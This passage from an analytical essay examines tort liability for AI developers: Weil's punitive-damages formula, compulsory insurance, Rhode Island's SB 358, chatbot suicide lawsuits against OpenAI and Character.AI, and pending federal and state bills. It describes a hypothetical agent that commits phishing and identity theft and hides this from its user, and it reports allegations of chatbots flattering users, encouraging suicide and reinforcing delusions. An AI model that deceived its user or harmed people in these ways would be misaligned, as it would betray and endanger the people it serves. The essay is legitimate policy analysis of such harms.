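- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss, N, is $10 million. Suppose also that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a near miss in which one person suffers $5 million of harm, and that EP equals EA. The developer will pay punitive damages in only one case out of a thousand, so the award must be a thousand times $10 million, or $10 billion, to make the developer bear the full risk. The formula gives the same answer because CT is $5 million times one in a thousand, or $5,000, and CP is a thousand times that amount.

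This result depends on CT being the harm expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but he also writes that estimating it just means working out how much compensable harm the system has "actually done". On that reading, CT would be $5 million and the award only $10 million. The developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it, so the expected cost would be $10,000, a thousandth of the risk.

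Weil's figures for the clinical trial have this problem. In his 2024 reply to critics, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, which he divides into punitive damages of $20 million per participant. Those awards make the developer bear the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the awards would have to total $20 billion.

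The larger awards are hard to collect and may be unconstitutional. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, so the award in the first example would use up the largest policy available. That award would also be 2,000 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages will satisfy due process. Weil acknowledges the Court's reluctance to allow high multiples but says that some precedents support them. He would also drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. State courts or legislatures could make that change, but they could not remove a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

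Someone must also estimate N. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so, then testify to a jury. He points out that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict their rules should be, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system had failed. He worries little about individual errors, as long as juries don't lean consistently in one direction. But experts disagree about these risks by factors of a thousand or more, and under his formula, overestimating N by a factor of a thousand makes the award a thousand times too high.

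### Whether chatbot suicides count as near misses

Weil's scheme works only if precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. Otherwise, the threat of punitive damages could lead a developer to suppress embarrassing small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. EP measures how much the precautions reduce the large harm relative to the small one. If a precaution that halves the plaintiff's expected harm also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.

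Most of the safeguards the Raines want would do little to prevent catastrophes. Age checks and parental controls would not stop a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen. Ending conversations about self-harm would not make an autonomous agent easier to control.

Some of the alleged failures are more general. Ramakrishnan notes that several complaints allege OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google product. A company that stopped cutting evaluations short might catch other dangers. Research into why training makes a model sycophantic might also help developers find models that deceive their users in more serious ways.

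However, a company that wants to avoid damages will usually choose the cheapest effective precaution, which for suicides is more likely to be a better filter than a new understanding of how models learn. Chatbot suicides therefore mostly do not meet Weil's condition. Ordinary punitive damages fit these cases better because the families accuse OpenAI of ignoring a danger it knew about, and a jury can punish that without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

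The formula does not enforce the condition, so a court would have to apply it separately. EP and EA affect only how plaintiffs divide the punitive damages. If suicides were the only compensable harm a model caused, EP would equal EA, and the families would collect punitive damages for the whole catastrophic risk even if precautions against suicide barely reduced that risk.

### Compulsory insurance and Rhode Island's SB 358

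Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage rising as their systems gain dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it could buy a policy or show that it could cover the losses itself. This guards against overconfident developers, because an insurer would also have to accept the risk and the developer would start paying for it at release. Abraham and Sharkey also treat the availability of insurance as relevant to how much liability is reasonable. Such policies would be hard to price, because insurers usually rely on past losses and there have been no AI catastrophes.

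Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, is a much narrower version of his ideas and contains no formula for punitive damages. He illustrates its purpose with an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims cannot win against the user, who behaved reasonably, and they may be unable to show what the developer should have done differently.

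Under the bill, as Weil describes it, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Some torts depend on a person's state of mind, so the bill lets a court presume that the AI had whatever intention the same behavior would suggest in a human, unless the developer rebuts that presumption. The bill's Senate sponsor, Victoria Gu, told the local news site What's Up Newp that it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI".

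The bill has not become law. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), it was introduced on February 21, 2025, and the last action came on March 18, when a Senate committee recommended holding it for further study. The tracker lists no votes.

Other campaigners would reserve strict liability for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that covers only the developers of the most powerful AI models, and only when the harm reaches a threshold such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Because the bill would count deaths over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, 100 suicides caused by one AI model might qualify. But the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, which is already one of the hardest parts of a single family's case. The bill would leave negligence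 and product liability in place for everyone else.

### Harm to users and harm to other people

Weil sees the Character.AI case as outside the problem he is trying to solve. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from when Garcia's suit was pending, he called it a "second party harm case", his term for user harm. He reasoned that companies already have some incentive to protect their customers, who can leave a dangerous product for a competitor. He was content for companies to handle such risks largely through disclosure and their terms of service. Where a contract did not block the claim, he thought ordinary negligence was "basically fine".

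He made an exception for users who lack information or need protection from their own choices, and mentioned that the Character.AI case involved a minor. He had no strong view on where courts should draw the line.

That exception covers much of TJLP's work, because several of the users in its cases were minors. A teenager in distress has trouble judging whether a chatbot is making things worse, and parents usually cannot see the conversations. Terms of service are also a weak defense against minors, because American law lets minors back out of most contracts.

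Weil's reasoning is doubtful for some adults too. The plaintiffs who allege delusions say that ChatGPT damaged the judgment they needed to stop using it. If people enjoy flattery, competition may push companies toward sycophancy. The parents in a wrongful death case also seek compensation for their own loss, and they never agreed to the chatbot's terms.

His conclusion about negligence is more persuasive than his faith in the market. The families allege that OpenAI failed to take already available precautions. Negligence law was made for accusations like that, so they don't need a court to declare chatbots abnormally dangerous.

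Harm to third parties should be closer to Weil's concerns, because the victims could not have protected themselves by switching to another chatbot. Such harm is at issue in the Adams case and in TJLP's suit for the husband who blames ChatGPT for his wife's attempt to kill him. Another firm represents victims of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Yet Weil doubts that strict liability fits such cases. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked him about a user who discusses a planned rampage with a chatbot and gets some encouragement. Weil compared the chatbot to a friend who calls a murder plan a decent idea, and said the law would not generally hold the friend responsible. He saw a strong First Amendment reason for caution, though he said he was no expert on it. He also knew of no product liability case that a plaintiff had won when the product caused injury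 only by influencing another person's actions. The phishing agent is different because it commits the wrong itself.

Labenz objected, with good reason, that a chatbot is unlike a friend because its developer decides in detail how it should behave and can be expected to make it more reliable than a random person. The husband also alleges that ChatGPT fueled somebody's delusions, which goes beyond a friend's single careless remark.

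Weil's economic and legal arguments are in tension here. His economic argument depends on who bears the risk, and it gives courts a reason to take the husband's claim seriously because he bore a risk that OpenAI and its customer benefited from. But Weil's version of strict liability would probably not reach the claim, because his legal argument depends on who committed the wrong, and that was the wife. SB 358 would fit the claim poorly for the same reason. The husband would have to rely on negligence and product liability, as most of TJLP's clients do.

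Weil suggested that a developer might be liable if its chatbot had no way to report a user who was planning violence. That theory could help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if they can show that OpenAI had enough warning to act.

Ramakrishnan offers a proposal that suits the chatbot cases better. When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide or confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting against him, he would let the jury infer that the developer was negligent. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, but would not need further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow a similar inference in other accidents that usually result from negligence. The change would make these cases cheaper to bring and probably raise the value of settlements.

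He accepts that plaintiffs might then do less to uncover how a company made its decisions, work that can benefit the public. But he expects them to keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages.

Ramakrishnan also identifies a gap in negligence law that could affect TJLP's living clients. The law usually protects people from physical injury, but from purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Someone who lost money or a professional reputation after a chatbot encouraged a delusion might have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care when a model behaves in a way that would be seriously wrongful in a human.

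### Should tort law only fill gaps?

In a 2024 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role than Weil does, describing it as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives. According to Weil's reply, they doubted that tort law could handle very large harms or keep up with the technology, and worried that some developers would go ahead regardless of the financial risk. They also suggested that lawmakers could learn from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear power companies' liability and requires them to carry insurance up to the cap.

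Weil replied that punitive damages for near misses can deal with very large harms, and that compulsory insurance can restrain reckless developers. He rejected the nuclear comparison because engineers know how to make a power plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A regulator therefore cannot simply prescribe the right precautions. He would rather make companies search for them, since they have most of the expertise. A cap on liability would give them less reason to search, because the public would bear the losses from the worst outcomes.

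Weil acknowledges that a developer has little reason to fear punitive damages if its dangerous system is unlikely to cause a near miss before a catastrophe. Larger awards can't fully solve this problem. In the earlier example, if the near miss were as unlikely as the catastrophe, the formula would require an award of $10 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay any more than it could pay for the catastrophe.

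Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists other problems. Safety research benefits companies that did not pay for it, so liability alone will produce too little of it. He suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage more. Nobody is likely to win damages for election interference, or for a company's role in speeding up a race between developers. Companies might move to countries with weaker liability rules. Governments can often block suits against themselves, so they would face little liability if they took over the leading AI laboratories.

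Ramakrishnan has since become more convinced that regulation is necessary. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are emerging. He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take greater risks, since it would have little left to lose and a breakthrough might save it. He suggests that lawmakers, if they do rely on tort law, consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harms they cause.

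Weil's and Ramakrishnan's proposals are closer than the labels "centerpiece" and "gap-filler" suggest. Compulsory insurance is a form of regulation, as Weil partly concedes when he calls it "a bit of a hybrid". They differ mainly on who must be satisfied before a developer can release a dangerous system. Weil would rely on an insurer with its own money at stake, while Ramakrishnan wants government officials or independent experts to check that the developer has investigated the risks. Ramakrishnan's approach looks safer for the largest risks, because insurers have no record of catastrophic losses to guide them. For suicides and delusions, insurers could start to learn from the cases now in court.

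### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

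The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, not on tort law. This lets them seek an order before a catastrophe happens, whereas under Weil's approach no one can sue until there has been at least a near miss. But it also requires far more of the judge. Under Weil's scheme, a company could continue if it was willing to pay for the risk, and a court would never have to decide whether frontier development should go on. A judge who ordered a halt would be deciding that question for five companies, while their foreign competitors would remain free to continue.

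The nonprofits may also have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The Raines can show a jury the months of conversations that preceded their son's death, whereas the nonprofits mainly complain about a disaster that has not happened.

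## Are lawsuits too slow, and do they hold back innovation?

Critics of governing AI through lawsuits say that courts act too late to matter and that they could deter companies from useful work. Both criticisms could be true of different companies, because a large developer might be barely affected by a lawsuit that would ruin a startup. They are harder to reconcile for a single company, since a court that never affects its decisions can't deter it from useful work either.

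### How long the cases take

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, and his mother sued eight months later. Judge Conway ruled seven months after that, and the case settled in January 2026, about 15 months after filing and almost two years after Setzer's death. That is fairly quick for a wrongful death suit against large companies, but only because the case never reached trial.

*Raine* has moved more slowly. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025. A few days later, as Hyperdimensional notes, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that drew wide attention to the model's sycophancy. Raine's parents sued that August. The case still had no reported ruling in October 2026, when OpenAI was rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A verdict about GPT-4o may offer little guidance on agents that act on a user's behalf, though some lessons, such as the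 need to test long conversations, would still apply.

Weil conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that judge-made law, which works well when things move slowly, could fail if developers make the crucial decisions before courts finish the first cases. Courts have to wait for a case before they can set out a rule, so he sees a role for legislation that clarifies the rules. But he also argues that the expectation of liability shapes a company's conduct, so a developer may take more care years before any verdict.

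Delay alone does not destroy that incentive. Suppose a company expects to pay $50 million in five years and can earn 10 percent a year on its money until then. The payment is equivalent to about $31 million today, which is still worth considerable effort to avoid. If the company also thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of losing, the expected cost falls to about $6 million. In this example, doubt about who will win weakens the incentive much more than the wait does. Slow courts weaken it further mainly by prolonging that doubt.

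The law is uncertain enough that a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise either that the risk is large or that it is small. Weil said in the same interview that free models would fall outside product liability. If he is right, anyone injured while using a free version of ChatGPT would have to sue for negligence.

The social media litigation took longer than *Garcia*. SMVLC opened in 2021 to sue technology companies, and a jury returned a verdict against Instagram and YouTube in March 2026. A child who was 12 when the firm opened was about 17 by the verdict. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, settled claims much like those that states now bring against OpenAI, in what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement. Chatbot plaintiffs may not need as long, because their lawyers can reuse arguments about addictive design and children's data, although the jury's verdict does not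 bind other courts.

Congress has not been faster than the courts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The objection that courts are slow is therefore a much stronger argument for a regulator with existing powers than for waiting for Congress.

### What settlements leave undecided

Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, lists three legal questions that the Character.AI settlements leave open: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, how to prove that it caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes. Calvert believes the First Amendment does protect it, and thinks this question may be decisive. If courts agreed with him, most plaintiffs would have to meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement to violence, which few conversations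 with a chatbot could satisfy.

A company facing many suits can also choose which ones to settle. It has most reason to settle with the families who have the strongest evidence and fight a weaker case to judgment. The first appellate precedent could then favor developers more than a ruling in a typical case would. Undisclosed settlement terms also weaken the economic deterrent, because other developers cannot see what a similar failure would cost them.

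Even so, a series of settlements could deter companies without setting a precedent. Calvert expects more suits, partly because law firms now advertise for clients whom chatbots have harmed. If enough of these clients win payments, developers will have to budget for such claims whatever the appeals courts decide.

### Have the suits changed the chatbots?

Companies have changed their products during the litigation, but the dates do not show that the litigation caused the changes. Character.AI's app lost its 12-and-up age rating after Sewell's death but two months before Garcia sued. Her suit therefore cannot have caused that change, though fear of a lawsuit might have.

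Calvert quotes a joint statement that Character.AI and SMVLC issued when the settlement became public, which praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. SMVLC had spent more than a year accusing the company of endangering children, so its agreement carries some weight. But opposing parties often negotiate such statements when they settle, and this one doesn't replace an independent test of whether teenagers are safer.

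The timing suggests that the Raines' lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI. The Raines sued on August 26, 2025, and by October Altman was writing about the restrictions OpenAI had put on ChatGPT because of mental health concerns. But in between, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how companies test companion chatbots and limit their use by children, and Senators Durbin and Hawley announced their liability bill on September 30. Reporters were covering Adam's death throughout, and states were taking an interest in companion chatbots.

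So many pressures arrived within about five weeks that nobody can say how much of the change the lawsuit caused. The pressures were also connected, because the Raines' complaint gave reporters and legislators quotations from the chat logs that they could not easily have obtained otherwise. A suit can therefore influence a company through publicity even if the plaintiffs lose.

Comparing OpenAI with developers that nobody had sued would help a little. If they made the same changes at the same time, something affecting the whole industry was probably the cause. But that could include fear of being sued next, which is how tort law is supposed to work. Better evidence may come from the coordinated proceeding in California, where the plaintiffs can ask for internal messages about why OpenAI changed ChatGPT and when it first considered doing so.

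Plaintiffs in California generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. In 1974, however, the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines may therefore be able to cite safeguards OpenAI added after Adam's death as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The exception could in theory make a company hesitate to add safeguards, but leaving a known danger in place would expose it to more suits and to punitive damages.

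The changes may also have been too small. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that some of its guardrails are still easy to get around and that it has rushed out successive models without enough safety testing. If these allegations are accurate, more than a year of private lawsuits had not made OpenAI as careful as tort theory would predict.

### The innovation objection

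Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 for a ten-year federal moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation. According to Weil, Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because social norms around AI are still forming and the technology is not yet well understood. Weil reports that Frazier also thinks judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

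Weil replies that unsettled norms and officials' lack of expertise are reasons to prefer liability, because it leaves companies to find the right precautions themselves. This is a good answer under strict liability, where the court never has to judge the precautions. It is weaker for the chatbot suits, which rely mainly on negligence and design defect claims. A jury in *Raine* will need some idea of what a careful chatbot maker does, and there is little settled practice to guide it.

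On differing state rules, Weil points out that the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. He goes too far when he says that strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it has no compliance requirements that could vary. If Rhode Island adopted strict liability and Texas kept negligence, the same accident could cost a developer millions in one state and nothing in the other. But that difference would not force the developer to build two chatbots, which is what people mainly fear from a patchwork of rules. Court orders are more likely to conflict, since one judge might require age checks that another thought unnecessary. Weil accepts that there is a case for making the liability rules federal.

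The burden on small firms is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI can absorb the cost of preparing for trial, but a startup with a dozen employees might go bankrupt before it could show that its product was safe. Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, because a small company's chatbot can injure a teenager as badly as a large company's can. Lawmakers could instead place more of the liability on the companies that train the underlying models, as Rhode Island's SB 358 would in some cases.

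Weil thinks the general fear that liability will hold back innovation is overstated. If AI is as valuable as he and Frazier both believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. He compares this to charging a power company for its pollution, which discourages only electricity that does more harm than good.

The comparison assumes that a company collects most of the value it creates, and a chatbot maker may not. If a chatbot talks ten people out of suicide and contributes to the death of an eleventh, the company earns at most a few subscription fees from the ten but could owe millions for the eleventh. A company that considered only money might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone, and several more people would die. This is a good reason to prefer design-defect law to strict liability for such conversations, because a jury that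 weighs a design's risks against its benefits can take the ten into account.

Dean Ball shares some of Frazier's worries but reaches a different conclusion. He writes in Hyperdimensional that the tort system, left unchecked, "really could squash the American AI industry". He is concerned about lawsuits over frivolous harms or harms that a company could not reasonably have prevented. He puts *Raine* in neither group and calls it the tort system "working as designed", because it brought to court a real harm that regulators had missed.

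Ball compares lawsuits to OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment, under which the company releases increasingly capable models so that society can learn from experience. Some of that experience will be injuries, and Americans often go to court over who should pay for them. Ball wants legislation to guide judges in applying existing tort law to AI, without shielding developers from it. He also wants technical standards for the minimum care a chatbot should take with children and people in distress. Such standards would address much of Frazier's complaint about unsettled norms and let a small company know in advance what a court is likely to expect.

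They would not help much with models that people download and run on their own computers. Ball asks what will happen when such a model is involved in a death like Adam's. The developer could not have monitored the conversation or ended it. If courts treat monitoring as part of reasonable care, developers may stop releasing such models, and researchers and small businesses would lose tools they rely on.

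There is little evidence so far that the lawsuits have held back innovation. Frazier and Ball are making predictions. Altman's remark about lost enjoyment describes a real drawback but does not show that lawsuits caused it. OpenAI launched its new agents while facing dozens of suits, so the suits do not appear to have stopped it from releasing products. The effect on smaller companies would be harder to detect, because a startup that abandons a mental health chatbot on its lawyer's advice rarely announces it.

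### Bills that would change the rules

Congress could settle some of these disputes by creating new rights to sue, or it could end many of the suits by displacing state law with federal law (preemption). The moratorium that Frazier supported, which did not become law, might have ended many suits this way. A Senate Commerce Committee paper argued that the moratorium would block wrongful death and product liability cases, because the Supreme Court has treated such claims as a form of state regulation.

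In later drafts, legislators have mostly tried to preserve tort claims. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would for three years preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, and would not preempt state laws of general applicability. Trahan's office writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would also preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims".

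That protection matters to the families suing OpenAI, who mainly accuse the company of rushing its safety testing before releasing GPT-4o. Under the draft, such testing counts as development, so without an exception for common law, OpenAI could argue that federal law barred their claim.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still opposed the draft, calling preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He objected that it would stop state legislators from responding to new harms. If he is right about that, private lawsuits would become more important, since they would be one of the few state-level remedies left.

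The six representatives who had backed the draft introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and is listed as pending there in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). BillTrack50 says the bill would preempt new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. If that description is accurate, an ordinary suit over a teenager's death should survive, but a claim that a developer negligently failed to investigate or disclose a catastrophic risk would be more likely to be preempted.

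Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a broader bargain, which would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. They had published no text by mid-September, so its effect on tort claims was unknown. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would do more for plaintiffs. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, and might leave much general state law in place. Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, considered it unlikely to advance in that form.

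The AI LEAD Act would help TJLP's clients more directly than the other bills that would expand liability. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) says the act would classify AI systems as products, which would resolve the first of Calvert's open questions. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2025) notes that a business using someone else's AI system could seek dismissal from a suit if the developer was available and solvent, which would ease the burden on some small firms. Families would still have to prove causation, and developers could still raise a First Amendment defense, which Congress cannot remove by statute.

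Two proposals from October 2026 focus on AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft addresses the kind of harm that concerns Weil most, but it may do little for people injured by their own conversations with a chatbot.

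None of these federal proposals appears to have become law, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Those bills will need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

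OpenAI backed a liability bill in Illinois, SB 3444, but the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315. It requires yearly independent audits of the safety practices behind frontier models (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The audits could also help plaintiffs, because a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.

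### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can act without waiting for new legislation. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they share the same counsel and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each sued in their own state's courts. Florida sued in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims, which somewhat supports Frazier's worry about inconsistency.

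The states argue that OpenAI's assurances of safety were unfounded, citing encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and reinforcement of delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a count about testing autonomous agents.

These suits avoid some of the hardest legal problems the families face. A state that accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the main accusation concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, so the company could address part of it by promising less, without making the chatbot safer.
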